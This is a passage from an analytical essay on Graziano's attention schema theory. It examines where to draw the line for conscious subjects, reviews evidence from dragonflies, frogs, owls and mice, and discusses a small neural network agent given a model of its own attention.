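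The theory therefore allows two possible cut-offs. The schema cut-off counts every system that controls its attention with an attention schema, while the content cut-off counts only those whose schema contains the right information. *Consciousness in Solitude* (Rahimian, 2021) adopts the schema cut-off, holding that anything with an attention schema is conscious. On this view, a simpler brain still has experience, though a less sophisticated one.

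Suppose a room contains a woman, a frog and the corrected spotlight. Suppose also that the frog has a schema of the kind Graziano and Webb propose, and that we count the spotlight's pointing as attention. There are three subjects in the room by the schema cut-off, and probably one by the content cut-off. Even if both rules were perfectly precise and none of the three were a borderline case, the number of subjects would still be in doubt, because it depends on which rule we apply.

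Graziano and Webb do not make it quite clear whether they think frogs have experiences. They write that most people would probably not recognise what frogs and fish have as consciousness. This could mean that frogs have no experience, or that their experience is too unlike ours for us to recognise. *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, their chapter about designing a machine that claims to be aware, describes the rudiments of consciousness as extremely ancient and widespread among animals. That leaves open whether a rudiment of consciousness is enough to make a frog a subject.

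### What the right content might be

In the apple example, the woman's schema depicts her attention as a mental possession of the apple, located inside her, that enables her to react. If the right content has to include all of this, few animals may have it. The hardest requirement to meet seems to be depicting the possession as non-physical, since an animal presumably has no concept of the physical.

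But the schema may not have to contain the information that awareness is non-physical. As Graziano and Webb describe it, the schema leaves out the physical mechanism. The woman needs concepts to conclude from this gap that her awareness is non-physical, but she doesn't need them to have the schema. Graziano and Webb compare this to white light, which the visual system models as pure brightness although it is a mixture of colours. The visual system does this even in people who have never thought about optics.

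Omitting the mechanism cannot be enough, because almost any model does that. The spotlight's register, for example, contains nothing about the bulb or the motor. The schema would also have to contain something positive, such as that an agent has hold of a target and can therefore act on it or remember it.

Some evidence also suggests that people's own schemas depict attention as partly physical. Graziano and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Guterstam and others in 2018, in which people saw a face gazing at an object and judged how the object might tip over. They judged as though the gaze were gently pushing the object, but when questioned, they showed no knowledge of having done so. The effect disappeared when the face wore a blindfold or the experimenters said it was attending to something farther away. Graziano and colleagues connect this result to the old and widespread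 belief that the mind is an energy-like substance that can flow out of the eyes. A medieval villager who believed this was surely as much a subject as anyone alive now, so it seems wrong to require that a subject's schema depict attention as wholly non-physical.

The same experiment bears on creatures without concepts, because it suggests that a brain can model attention in a way that its owner neither believes in nor can report. Graziano and Webb say that their imaginary machine has language and higher thought only so that we can question it. Without these abilities, it would be more like a rat than a person, but it would still have its models of itself, the apple and its attention, which they take to be enough for awareness of the apple. The experiment does not show that rats have such models, however. The participants were human, and a lifetime of talking about minds may have partly shaped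 their model of attention.

Since a rat can't answer questions, we would have to infer the content of its attention schema from how the rat uses it. Graziano and Webb expect an attention schema to connect to every kind of information that its owner can attend to. If a rat learned to predict how its attention would respond to sights, and could then do the same for sounds and memories without further training, that would suggest that it has a general model of mentally grasping things rather than a record of where its eyes are pointing. But an animal that could attend only to sights would meet Graziano and Webb's requirement with a far simpler schema.

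A schema could also miss the content cut-off by being too accurate. A machine's model of its attention might list the strength of every signal and the circuits that boost it. The machine might control its attention very well, but if asked how it was related to the apple, it would describe a competition among signals and have no basis for claiming mental possession of the apple. If being a subject requires a caricature of attention, making a schema more accurate could turn a subject into a non-subject, and "rich enough" would be a misleading description of what a schema has to be.

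### The specificity problem

It is also hard to say which details matter in other theories of consciousness. Shevlin's *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021) points out that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply to animals and machines, because these are unlikely to share the human mind's exact organisation. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about Shevlin's article, uses the example of global workspace theory. According to that theory, people are conscious of the information that their brains make available to many systems at once. A simple device can share information among all its parts too, and it is unclear whether it would also need planning, self-awareness or memory for past events to be conscious.

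Attention schema theory faces this problem in each of the six respects. For instance, Graziano and colleagues suggest that when people claim to have a conscious mind, they rely on the brain network they use to understand other minds. Relying on that network could be a requirement for being a subject or just a fact about humans. Rahimian argues that it is not a requirement, disputing a theory by Axel Cleeremans and colleagues that consciousness depends partly on a rich social environment. An animal would benefit from modelling its own attention even if it lived alone, and its descendants could later apply the model to others. This makes it plausible that attention schemas could evolve without social life, but it does not establish that such a schema would have the right content.

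Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, raise a closely related objection, which they call the other systems argument. They compare consciousness to Microsoft Word, which runs on several operating systems. You could describe the hardware and software that run Word under Windows without knowing what another machine would need to run it. Similarly, they argue, we cannot use attention schema theory to determine which other systems are conscious until someone defines what counts as modelling attention.

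A defender of the theory can reply that the schema's function is to help control attention, and that we can ignore any human detail this function does not require. This is a good reason to ignore what the schema is made of, but it does not help us choose between the two cut-offs, because the schema that Graziano and Webb propose for the optic tectum has the same function.

Shevlin's solution starts from an approach by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who looks for abilities that seem to depend on conscious perception in humans and then tests whether animals have them. Shevlin would use such findings and the theories to correct each other. In the masked-dot experiments, people's control of their attention changed when they were unaware of the dot. If an animal's control changed in the same way under similar conditions, its schema would probably resemble ours in at least one important respect.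 More evidence of this kind could show that the animal is more or less like us, but it could not by itself settle how similar the animal must be to count as a subject.

Perhaps nothing determines how much a schema must contain before its owner counts as a subject. Birch considers the view that consciousness is a material property which we can identify only through scientific discovery, not by analysing the concept. He argues that if this view is correct, it is indeterminate which property the concept refers to. Several properties always occur together in fully conscious humans but occur separately in other animals, and nothing in our use of the concept picks out one of them.

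The two cut-offs, having an attention schema and having one with the right content, may be an example. An ordinary adult meets both, so the human case gives us no reason to connect the word "conscious" with one rather than the other. A frog might clearly have a schema that clearly lacked the right content, and it could still be indeterminate whether the frog was a subject, even though its schema was not a borderline case. But Birch's conclusion depends on the view he starts from, which Graziano may not accept. Graziano is mainly explaining why people believe they have a non-physical awareness, and he could choose a cut-off by definition.

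### The small network argument

Defining attention modelling precisely raises another difficulty, because a tiny network might meet the definition. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) claims that for each theory it discusses, one can describe a tiny network that meets the theory's conditions but that few people would call conscious. Some theories, for example, trace consciousness to recurrent processing, in which signals feed back to where they came from. Two neurons connected to each other already do this. Another theory requires a competition in which the winner settles into a stable state, and seven neurons are enough for that.

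Herzog and colleagues consider several ways to exclude these networks. One is to require more neurons, but ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no better suited to produce consciousness than three. Another is to require complexity, but a network of nine neurons in three loosely connected groups scores highly on a published measure of complexity. Requiring attention does not help either, since attention may take only one extra input from a few more cells. They believe the argument also applies to theories based on metarepresentation, in which a system represents its own states. Attention schema theory belongs to this broad family.

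The corrected spotlight is a very simple system that meets the schema cut-off. Moving a light may not really be attention, but an engineer could use the same controller to strengthen one of eight signals in a circuit at the expense of the others, which is attention as Graziano and Webb define it. Someone who adopts the schema cut-off would then have to accept that a handful of switches is a subject, or add a further requirement.

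The content cut-off supplies such a requirement, and Doerig and colleagues think it may protect the theory. A schema has to describe what attention is as well as where it is pointing, so it plausibly has to be reasonably complex. They warn, however, that a computational definition of "modelling attention" could remove this protection. If the definition only requires a map of where processing is strongest, a very small network can meet it, and systems that are far too simple may qualify. Without a precise definition, though, it is unclear which systems qualify.

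We could try to write a definition that is both precise and demanding, by requiring the schema to represent an agent, a target, the agent's hold on the target, and what the agent can do as a result. Adding a few switches to the spotlight and labeling them accordingly would not be enough, because what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. For the same reason, a program that prints "I have a mental possession of the apple" does not have an attention schema if the sentence plays no part in controlling its attention. The machine would have to use the new switches, for example to plan around the limits of its own attention. That is harder to build, but a fairly small program could probably still do it.

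Graziano and Webb's more radical reply follows from their claim that nothing generates awareness. They think it is a mistake to ask how a network produces an inner feeling. A small network with all the information in a person's schema would have the same basis as a person for claiming to be aware. This reply is consistent, but it again raises the doubt whether we are counting subjects or only systems that regard themselves as subjects.

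One weakness of the small network argument is that it relies on our confidence that tiny networks have no experience. Doerig and colleagues point out that researchers cannot experimentally compare a conscious condition with an unconscious one in small networks, as they can in people who do or do not see a masked dot. They use this against theories that accept consciousness in small networks, since any line such a theory draws will be arbitrary. But the same lack of evidence makes it hard to show that the networks are not conscious.

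A low cut-off affects the count of subjects most within a single brain. Doerig and colleagues observe that the human brain has more than ten billion neurons, so if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, one head may contain billions of conscious subsystems. Counting by attention schemas would not necessarily give so high a number, because most groups of ten neurons presumably do not control attention with a model of it, but the count could still be well above one if the brain has many small controllers of its own. Herzog and colleagues also ask what would happen if two conscious networks of three neurons each were connected. The result might be one consciousness, still two, or new ones in different groupings of the six neurons. A demanding content cut-off would exclude networks that small, but the same questions would arise for larger systems that met it.

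### Experience with no sign of an attention schema

The small network argument suggests that attention schema theory may imply too many subjects, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in a 2020 commentary on the article by Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues that it implies too few. His main example is non-dual awareness, a state that people report mostly from meditation. They describe being awake and aware, but with no division between themselves and an object, no sense of time or place, no self, and no focus or control of attention. Metzinger thinks the existence of such states immediately falsifies the theory. His other examples are the complete loss of the sense of self that drugs such as DMT can cause, and certain experiences during dreamless sleep.

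Metzinger suspects that the simplest experience is a model of tonic alertness, the capacity to sustain attention for an extended period without an outside cue, rather than a model of attention itself. Alertness depends on arousal, which the brain has to regulate in order to wake and sleep. In his account, the feeling of wakefulness is the brain's representation of its alertness, and a person can have this feeling without attending to anything in particular. The experience would represent what the person is able to come to know, before any division into a knower and things known.

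For the spotlight, the counterpart would be a gauge that shows whether the lamp has enough power to light a position, but not which position is lit. If the gauge reads the same wherever the light points, it carries no information about that position, so *I*(*A*;*M*) = 0 and it fails even the information test. It might pass similar tests as a model of the power supply. A machine with this gauge and no register would not be a subject by the rule for attention schemas, but it would have a crude version of the kind of model Metzinger connects with minimal experience.

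Graziano and colleagues write in the article that there is no clear evidence of awareness without attention, and a defender of the theory could challenge the reports on that basis. A person who later describes a non-dual state must have stored some information about it, and an attention schema with unusual content could have supplied that information. The schema might have depicted attention with no target, or it might have lost its connection to the model of the self. As Metzinger notes, Graziano has written about awareness detached from both subject and object. A schema can work without its owner noticing it, so the meditator's impression that attention was absent does not show that the schema was absent.

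Measuring attention during the state itself would help, but the usual tests require people to watch a screen and press a key when a target appears, which would probably end the state. Researchers therefore depend on what meditators say afterwards. According to attention schema theory, introspection gives a distorted picture of how the brain works, which is a reason to be cautious about these reports. But the theory's defenders can't simply dismiss them, because the theory is meant to explain why people describe their awareness as they do.

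One could also widen the theory by counting a model of alertness as the poorest kind of attention schema, since alertness is a capacity for attention. This would cover Metzinger's examples, but a minimal schema would no longer have to track where attention is or help to direct it. Any system that monitored and regulated its own readiness to attend might qualify, including some that have no attention schema in the usual sense.

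The change would affect even the count for a single person. Suppose a meditator enters a non-dual state in which her attention schema actually stops working, while she remains aware. If we count only the systems that are currently using a schema to control their attention, we get zero subjects until the state ends, although there is one.

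## Animals with simple control of attention

The schema cut-off gave three subjects in the room with the woman, the frog and the spotlight, but only because we supposed that the frog has an attention schema. Graziano and Webb think that frogs do have one. In their 2017 chapter, they go through the animal kingdom from sponges to humans and judge, for most groups, whether the animals have an attention schema. They base these judgments partly on what biologists have observed in the animals and partly on what the theory implies must be there.

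### From sponges to mammals

Sponges have no nervous system and therefore no competing nerve signals. A hydra, a small relative of the jellyfish, has a net of nerve cells, and stimulating it at any point produces a general response. Graziano and Webb infer that hydras have little or no attention, because no signal seems to gain at the expense of the others. The ancestors of sponges and hydras may both have split from those of other animals around 700 million years ago, so attention probably evolved later.

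The first animal in the series with any attention is a crab, whose eye strengthens the signals from edges. The example comes from Barlow and Fraioli's 1978 study of *Limulus*, the horseshoe crab, which is more closely related to spiders than to true crabs. All of these animals are arthropods, so calling *Limulus* a crab doesn't weaken the argument.

In such an eye, neighbouring light-sensitive units suppress one another. Suppose each unit's output is its own light level minus a tenth of its two neighbours' combined light levels, and the light drops from 10 to 2 at the edge of a shadow. Well inside the bright area, the output is 10 − 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 8. The last bright unit before the edge has one dim neighbour, so its output is higher, at 10 − 0.1 × (10 + 2) = 8.8. The first unit in the shadow has an output of 2 − 0.1 × (10 + 2) = 0.8, while units deeper in the shadow have 1.6. The contrast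 between light and dark is therefore greatest at the edge.

Graziano and Webb count this as a simple form of attention but deny that the eye has any conscious experience, and they say the same of the human retina. The four tests for a model give no reason to disagree, since the eye contains the competition but no further state that could describe it. They suggest that such attention may be older than the split between arthropods and vertebrates, perhaps 650 million years ago. But they describe competition as a natural result of the way neurons excite and inhibit each other, which would make it easy to evolve more than once.

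Fish and frogs also have a central controller, the optic tectum, which combines information from several senses. Biologists have found it in every vertebrate they have checked, from lampreys to birds, so it is probably about as old as vertebrates themselves, which may have emerged 520 million years ago. So far, the chapter relies on anatomy and ordinary evolutionary reasoning. Graziano and Webb then argue that a central controller of attention requires an internal model, so the tectum must contain one. Their conclusion that frogs and fish have something "functionally similar" to consciousness depends on this inference.

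Mammals have a second control system in the cortex, which also handles covert and inward attention. Birds and reptiles have the wulst, a forebrain structure that probably shares an evolutionary origin with the cortex. Graziano and Webb speculate that all three groups have at least a simple form of what most people would recognise as conscious experience.

The evidence for the three groups is uneven, because nearly all the experiments on cortical attention used mammals, especially primates. Graziano and Webb write that the role of the corresponding structure in birds and reptiles, the wulst, is unknown, yet in the caption to their family tree of animals they describe it as a central controller of attention. Their verdict on a lizard depends on its wulst controlling its attention and doing so with a fairly rich model, neither of which the chapter establishes.

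### Almost every animal, or only vertebrates

A passage in the middle of the chapter is hard to fit into this series. It says that an attention schema must have evolved along with attention and should be present in almost every animal with a nervous system. The chapter's summary first mentions schemas in connection with the optic tectum, which only vertebrates have. A bee should have an attention schema according to the earlier passage, but the summary gives no reason to think it does.

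The two passages are compatible if almost every animal with a nervous system controls its attention centrally. Graziano and Webb say that any nervous system able to control attention should have at least a simple model of it. But in their family tree they attribute to arthropods only the kind of competition that occurs in the horseshoe crab's eye, and they do not discuss in the chapter whether an insect's brain can steer that competition. For anyone who accepts the schema cut-off, the answer greatly affects the number of subjects, because insects vastly outnumber vertebrates.

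For every animal except humans, the claim that it has an attention schema rests on the principle that controllers need models. The only experiments in the chapter that try to detect a schema's effect on the control of attention, the masked-dot experiment and others like it, were all done on people. Graziano and Webb state the principle in its stronger form, but a few sentences later they say only that a model can enhance control systems. In their 2015 article, they argue that the brain is "almost certain" to have an attention schema because attention is complex and models are useful for efficient control. That is reasonable to expect of a human brain, but it is much less clear that a frog's attention is complex enough for the argument to work.

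Graziano's popular essay *A New Theory Explains How Consciousness Evolved* describes the tectum differently. It says that the tectum models concrete objects such as the eyes and the head, while the cortex constructs an attention schema, because covert attention is too abstract to model in the same way. On that description, a frog has a kind of body schema but no attention schema, so it would fail even the schema cut-off.

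### A neuron that picks one target

Dragonflies catch small insects in the air, often out of a swarm, so they have to settle on one and ignore the others. Wiederman and O'Carroll (2013), in *Selective attention in an insect visual neuron*, described CSTMD1, a cell on each side of the dragonfly's brain whose activity reflects such a choice. When two small targets cross the part of the view that excites it, the cell fires as it would for one of them alone. The target it responded to varied between trials and sometimes changed partway through a trial.

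Lancer, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *A target-detecting visual neuron in the dragonfly locks-on to selectively attended targets*, made each target flicker at its own rate to find out which one the cell was following. They recorded from 26 dragonflies, fixed in front of a screen on which two dark squares rose side by side, about 20 degrees apart. The two squares flickered at either 8 and 12 times a second or 11 and 15. The cell fires more when a target contrasts strongly with its background, so its firing rose and fell with the flicker of the target it had selected. The researchers could identify the selected target this way in a little over 70 percent of trials.

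If one target had already been moving along its path before the other appeared, the cell tended to stay with the first, even when the second had higher contrast. The dragonfly's attention is therefore more sophisticated than the simplest version of the spotlight, which always falls on the strongest signal. But it need not involve a model, because a competition in which recent winners have an advantage would also tend to stay with the first target.

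The cell's most model-like feature is that it anticipates movement. In *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision* (2017), Wiederman and Fabian moved a black square up a screen for a second, then showed a square for 200 milliseconds at one of a hundred positions. In nine dragonflies, the cell responded over 50 percent more strongly than usual when the second square appeared just ahead of where the first had stopped, and up to 50 percent less strongly when it appeared in the surrounding area.

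They then left a gap of 300 milliseconds between the two squares, as if the prey had passed behind a leaf. During the gap, the region of heightened sensitivity spread forward to about where the first square would have been if it had kept moving. They confirmed this in another eight dragonflies with a square that moved at 40 degrees per second and so would have covered 12 degrees in 300 milliseconds. The response got no quick boost when the square jumped 12 degrees ahead without a pause, but it did when the square reappeared there after 300 milliseconds. The retina of a vertebrate can also keep up with a moving target, but when the target vanishes, the place where it was last seen stays sensitive.

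The boost can pass from one side of the brain to the other. In seven dragonflies, when one eye saw a target moving towards the middle of the view, the cell became more sensitive to targets that only the other eye could see. This cannot happen inside a single eye, so it involves more than the local competition in the horseshoe crab's eye.

### Predicting prey and predicting attention

The prediction test requires a prediction about attention, and the dragonfly's brain may only be predicting where the prey will go, so this doesn't establish that the dragonfly passes. A prediction of a midge's path is a model of an object, like the woman's model of the apple, rather than a model of attention. While an animal is attending to the midge, the two kinds of prediction give nearly the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking at a target that the animal is ignoring.

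In *Preattentive facilitation of target trajectories in a dragonfly visual neuron*, Lancer, Evans and colleagues (2022) showed dragonflies two targets rising 12 degrees apart for 400 or 800 milliseconds, then a single target that continued one of the two paths. If the brain predicts only the path of the selected target, the response to the final target should be boosted only on trials where it continues that path. But the responses were spread much as they were after a single target on the same path, which means that the boost occurred on nearly every trial. Flicker again showed which target the cell had selected. The final target continued the selected path on 126 trials and the ignored path on 128, and the responses did not differ significantly between the two sets.

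In terms of the information test, if the cell is equally likely to select either target, the uncertainty about where its attention is, *H*(*A*), is 1 bit. If a region of heightened sensitivity runs ahead of each target whichever one the cell selects, knowing about these regions doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so *I*(*A*;*M*) = 1 − 1 = 0. The dragonfly's predictions would carry information about its prey, but not about which prey it was attending to.

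The experiment does not show that the figure is exactly zero. The difference between selected and ignored paths narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the estimated effect was small. The result also applies only to targets on the same side of the view. When the targets are on opposite sides, selecting one suppresses the cell's response to the other for at least 200 milliseconds. Lancer and colleagues could not tell whether the brain makes no prediction for the ignored target or makes one that the suppression hides.

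Lancer and colleagues also report a finding that is a better candidate for a record of attention. On some trials, one target appeared before the other, and the cell usually selected the first. But on 25 trials it switched to the second, and the final target then continued the first target's path. The cell responded to this final target less strongly than on trials without a switch, but still much more strongly than to a target with no history. Lancer and colleagues compare this to inhibition of return, which Webb and colleagues found in people only when the dot was visible to them. The earlier targets had appeared in the same way on both sets of trials, so the difference seems to depend on what the cell had been attending to.

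However, 25 trials is a small sample, and the likely range for the size of the dragonfly effect includes zero. The suppression could also be a local after-effect of selection that fades without the brain keeping track of anything. It would pass the use test only if it influenced which target the cell selects next. It would pass the error test only if researchers could produce it at a place the cell had never attended to and show that this made the cell's later choices go wrong. Lancer and colleagues showed neither.

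Wiederman and Fabian say it is still unknown whether the targets' features alone determine which one the cell selects, or whether the dragonfly's own internal processes also play a part. If the targets alone determine it, the dragonfly has more elaborate selective attention than a horseshoe crab, but it may not control that attention in the sense that matters for an attention schema.

### Flies, crabs and locusts

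In fruit flies, researchers have measured selection across larger groups of neurons. *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* (2012) describes recordings from a tethered fly while two objects on opposite sides of it rotated around it. Electrical activity at 20 to 50 cycles per second rose for one object and fell for the other. *Behavioural and neural responses of crabs show evidence for selective attention* (2022) reports selection in true crabs too, in neurons that respond to things looming towards the animal.

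Locusts have similar neurons, but when two objects approach a locust at once, these neurons respond almost exactly as they would to a single object approaching from the average of the two directions. If one comes from 40 degrees to the left and the other from 20 degrees to the right, the response is about the same as for an object 10 degrees to the left, where there is no object. The locust's brain may still select targets for other purposes, so one neuron's behaviour is a poor guide to whether an animal has attention.

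These findings make it hard to confine arthropods to attention within the eye, as the chapter's family tree does, because selection also takes place in their brains. But the recordings measure the outcome of the selection, and none of them reveals a separate state that tracks this outcome and helps steer it. Elaborate behaviour does not establish that such a state exists either. Ehret and Romand (2022), in *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, point out that a male praying mantis can copulate without its head, because a cluster of nerve cells in its abdomen coordinates the movements.

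### The tectum in owls, mice and monkeys

Much of the evidence on how a tectum selects a target comes from barn owls. Shreesh Mysore, Eric Knudsen and their colleagues have shown that inhibitory circuits in the owl's midbrain suppress signals from competing stimuli, and that the network acts somewhat like a switch, favouring whichever stimulus is strongest. The network continually identifies the location with the highest priority and passes information from there to the forebrain.

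Activity in this network passes the information and use tests, since it indicates where the owl's attention is and helps determine where it goes. The sensors of the reflex spotlight also pass both tests. A location can have high priority because something loud and bright is there, and the network's activity would then describe the scene correctly even if the owl's attention were stuck elsewhere. To pass the error test, some part of the network would have to represent where attention is, separately from where it should go. The recordings do not show whether any part does, and it is also unknown whether the network passes the prediction test.

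Research on mammals casts doubt on the division of labour between tectum and cortex. Graziano and Webb describe the tectum as mainly a controller of overt attention, but *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (2022) links neurons in the superior colliculus, the mammalian tectum, to covert attention. Inactivating the superior colliculus in monkeys makes it harder for them to covertly select the signals they need for a judgement. To serve this structure well, a model of attention would have to cover more than eye and head movements.

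Its responses can also be less fixed than the word "reflex" suggests. In January 2026, *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus* compared mice trained on tasks with different demands. Several typical signs of attention in their neurons depended on whether the mice had learned that a stimulus mattered. These included some signs of automatic attention capture that researchers usually consider innate. But a frog has no mammalian cortex to send signals to its tectum, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to frogs.

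Covert attention in an animal also doesn't establish that the animal has a model of its own attention. UCSB's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025) describes an artificial network trained only to detect a target. The network was more accurate when the target appeared where a cue had pointed, which is a standard sign of covert attention in people and mice. Nobody had programmed the network to attend or given it a description of its attention, although training might have produced such a description.

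The researchers examined about 180,000 units in each of ten such networks. Some units responded less when a cue was present, and others were excited by a stimulus in one place and inhibited by a stimulus in another. According to UCSB's *New PNAS paper using CNN emergent attention mechanisms*, the researchers then found neurons of the same types in earlier recordings from the mouse superior colliculus. Such neurons could therefore belong to a system that simply became good at finding targets.

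| Candidate for a model | Information | Use | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ahead of a dragonfly's targets | Little or none about which target it selects | Probably | Untested | Of the prey |
| Suppression after a dragonfly's attention switches | Weak evidence | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Selective responses in flies and crabs | No state separate from the selection | – | – | – |
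| Priority signals in an owl's midbrain | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Attention-related activity in the superior colliculus of mice and monkeys | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested |

### Looking for the schema itself

No published experiment seems to test directly for an attention schema in a non-human animal. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) cites support for the theory from human studies, in which disrupting the model of attention affected the control of attention, and from preliminary computer modelling results.

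An experiment on rhesus monkeys comes closest to testing for an attention schema in animals. In 2021, Ben-Haim and colleagues reported that monkeys respond differently to stimuli they can easily see and those shown too briefly for that, just as people do when they are and are not aware of a stimulus. The method resembles that of McCormick's experiment, in which people could use a cue only when they were aware of it. Attention schema theory would predict this pattern in an animal whose schema sometimes fails to register what has drawn its attention. As with the human result, though, a stronger signal could produce the pattern without any schema. Monkeys are also among the animals whose status under the theory was least in doubt.

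Ehret and Romand compared a wider range of species. They identified signs in human brain recordings that a person has become aware of a stimulus, such as a particular wave about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, and then searched for the same signs in published recordings from animals. They found them in several mammals and one bird species. The results for one fish, one cephalopod and one insect were inconclusive.

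This boundary roughly matches the one in Graziano and Webb's chapter, but supports it only weakly. The inconclusive results for fish do not show that they lack awareness, and the comparison included no reptiles. The wave sometimes occurs in people who are unaware of the stimulus, so even in humans it is not a sure sign of awareness. Above all, it is a sign of awareness, not of a model that controls attention, so using it as evidence of a schema would assume that attention schema theory is correct.

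An animal that models the attention of others must have some model of attention, so social behaviour could be more direct evidence of one. Graziano and Webb suggest that a zebra would benefit from knowing whether a lion is aware of it, and they cite a study in which dogs at play seemed sensitive to whether their partners were paying attention. But a dog may only need to notice which way the other dog's head is pointing, which doesn't require a model of attention. To rule this out, an experiment would have to vary what the partner was attending to while its head and eyes stayed still. If primates, dogs and crows all inherited the ability to model others' attention from a common ancestor, it would be at least 350 million years old, but they could also have evolved it separately.

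### A test for a frog's tectum

Suppose researchers hold a frog's head still and show it two identical, worm-like moving dots, one on each side. They infer which dot it is attending to from how strongly its brain responds to a slight flicker in each. They also record from another group of neurons, in the tectum or connected to it, that might contain a model of this attention.

The neurons' activity will carry information about the dots, so the neurons could seem to track attention even if they track only the dots. The researchers should therefore measure how much the activity adds to what the display already reveals about the frog's attention, *I*(*A*;*M*|*S*) = *H*(*A*|*S*) − *H*(*A*|*S*,*M*), where *A* is the dot the frog attends to, *M* is the neurons' activity and *S* is the display. Because the dots are identical, the display leaves one bit of uncertainty about which one the frog attends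 to, if the frog has no preference for either side. The activity adds the full bit if it always matches the frog's choice, and nothing if it carries information only about the dots.

The selection itself would do the same, so recording is not enough. For the use test, the researchers would next have to alter the activity of these neurons alone and see whether the frog's attention moved. The error test would move attention while leaving the neurons unchanged. Suppose the frog is attending 10 degrees to the left, and a weak electric current in its tectum shifts its attention to 10 degrees to the right without changing the supposed model. A target now appears 30 degrees to the right. If the frog simply attends to wherever the target is, its attention will land on the target. But if it calculates each shift from a stored position, it will still use 10 degrees to the left as its starting point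 and shift its attention by 40 degrees. Because its attention is actually starting from 10 degrees to the right, it will land at 50 degrees. This 20-degree overshoot to the right would be hard to explain without a stored position.

For the prediction test, the researchers could repeatedly use a flash that draws the frog's attention away on some trials but not others, and check whether the neurons' activity changes before attention moves. The researchers would have to be able to predict the movement better from that activity than by assuming that attention will stay put or go where it is sent. The flash would need to fail on some trials because otherwise the neurons might only be reacting to flashes.

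The tests might fail whether or not a frog has a model of attention. A frog orients mainly by turning its head and body, and it may not shift its attention at all when its head is fixed. The researchers would then have to let it turn, and an overshoot could come from a mistaken record of where its head was pointing. Graziano's essay and the 2017 chapter differ on whether such a record is a model of attention or of the head. If an animal's attention always went where its head went, no recording could show which description was correct.

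Suppose instead that the frog passes every test with its head still. That would be good evidence that it has a model of its attention. If the model were accurate, the frog would clearly meet the schema cut-off, and the remaining doubt would be whether its schema has the right content. But the tests might also show that the neurons correctly predict the next movement of attention 56 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the simple assumption, and that the model corrects one error in twenty. Testing more frogs would make those figures more precise, but it wouldn't show whether such a model is good enough to be an attention schema.

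## Simple artificial agents with models of their own attention

Nobody seems to have run such a test on a frog. A computer program would be much easier to test, because its makers can read every number inside it, switch off any part, and replay the same situation thousands of times. Several groups have built small programs that control a simple form of attention, and have compared versions with and without a model of that attention.

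### An agent that plays catch

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a neural network to play a simple video game. A ball, shown as one black pixel, falls down a 10-by-10-pixel screen in ten steps, and the agent tries to catch it with a three-pixel-wide paddle in the bottom row. The ball starts at a random place in the top row, moves diagonally until it is above a randomly chosen landing place, and then drops straight down. The agent therefore can't tell from the first few steps where the ball will land.

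At every step, each pixel without the ball has a 50 percent chance of turning black, which makes the ball very hard to find. Only the bottom row and a 3-by-3-pixel square, the spotlight, are free of this noise. The agent can move the spotlight one pixel per step in any of eight directions. Wilterson and Graziano treat the spotlight as a simple kind of visual attention, since it makes the signal from one region clearer than the rest. Each game starts with the spotlight on the ball, as if the ball's appearance had captured the agent's attention, and the agent then has to keep the spotlight on the ball.

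The agent also receives a second array of 10 by 10 pixels, which is the attention schema that Wilterson and Graziano gave it. A black 3 by 3 square in this array shows where the spotlight is. Everything else is grey, and the ball does not appear.

The network has three layers of 200 units. It receives both arrays for the current step and every earlier step of the game, up to 2,000 pixels in all. It learns by trial and error, gaining half a point for each step the spotlight covers the ball and losing half a point for each step it doesn't. It also gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss, so a perfect game is worth 10 × 0.5 + 2 = 7 points. At first the network has no information about which pixels are next to each other, which array each pixel belongs to, or the fact that it controls a paddle.

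Wilterson and Graziano trained five such agents on 150,000 games each, starting each agent from different random connections. By the end, the agents scored about 3.5 of the 5 points for tracking, so the ball was in the spotlight on about 8.5 of the 10 steps. They scored about 0.8 of the 2 points for catching, so they caught about seven balls in ten. Both scores became much worse when the experimenters filled the spotlight with noise, which shows that the agents were relying on the spotlight.

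The experimenters then restored the spotlight and blanked the second array instead, but only during test games. The agents could still move the spotlight and see clearly inside it, but they were far worse at tracking and catching the ball. In the last experiment, the second array was blank from the start of training. After the same number of games, these agents scored only about 0.4 for tracking, meaning the ball was in the spotlight on about 54% of steps.

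Wilterson and Graziano argue that an agent without the array was not bound to fail, because the screen itself shows where the spotlight is, as a clear patch in a noisy field. The patch is not easy to pick out, though. With the ball inside it, the spotlight has one black pixel out of nine. A patch of pure noise has no more than one black pixel about 2 percent of the time (10 of the 512 possible patterns), and such a patch could occur in more than fifty places on the screen. On average, then, about one other patch looks just as clear at any given step. An agent could rule out most of these false matches by comparing several steps, but it would have to learn how.

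Wilterson and Graziano found that a ready-made model of attention made control far easier for one small network. They accept that a larger network, or more training, might have achieved control without the model, so their result doesn't establish that every controller of attention needs one.

### Whose model it is

The experimenters supplied the array, and the program that runs the game updates it. The network just reads it, so it is debatable whether the agent has a model of its attention or only access to one. Suppose the woman in the kitchen wore glasses that tracked what she was attending to and displayed it on her phone. The display might help her concentrate, but few people would say her brain had gained an attention schema.

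However, a brain's controller of attention would also need a source of information. The body schema depends on signals from the joints and muscles, and nobody concludes that the schema belongs to the joints and muscles. Presumably the controller's use of the signals is what matters, but Wilterson and Graziano measured the agents' scores, not the activity of their 600 units. If we count only the network as the agent, it has a reading of its attention, like the signal from the axle sensor in the eight-position example. If we also count the array and the code that updates it, the agent has a model, but the code maintains that model rather than the network.

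The array is also never wrong during normal play, so the error test is hard to apply. The experimenters could have moved the black square two columns away from the spotlight's true position and checked whether the agent steered the spotlight past the ball, as it probably would have. Blanking the array shows that the agent used it, but not that the agent used the square as a stand-in for the spotlight.

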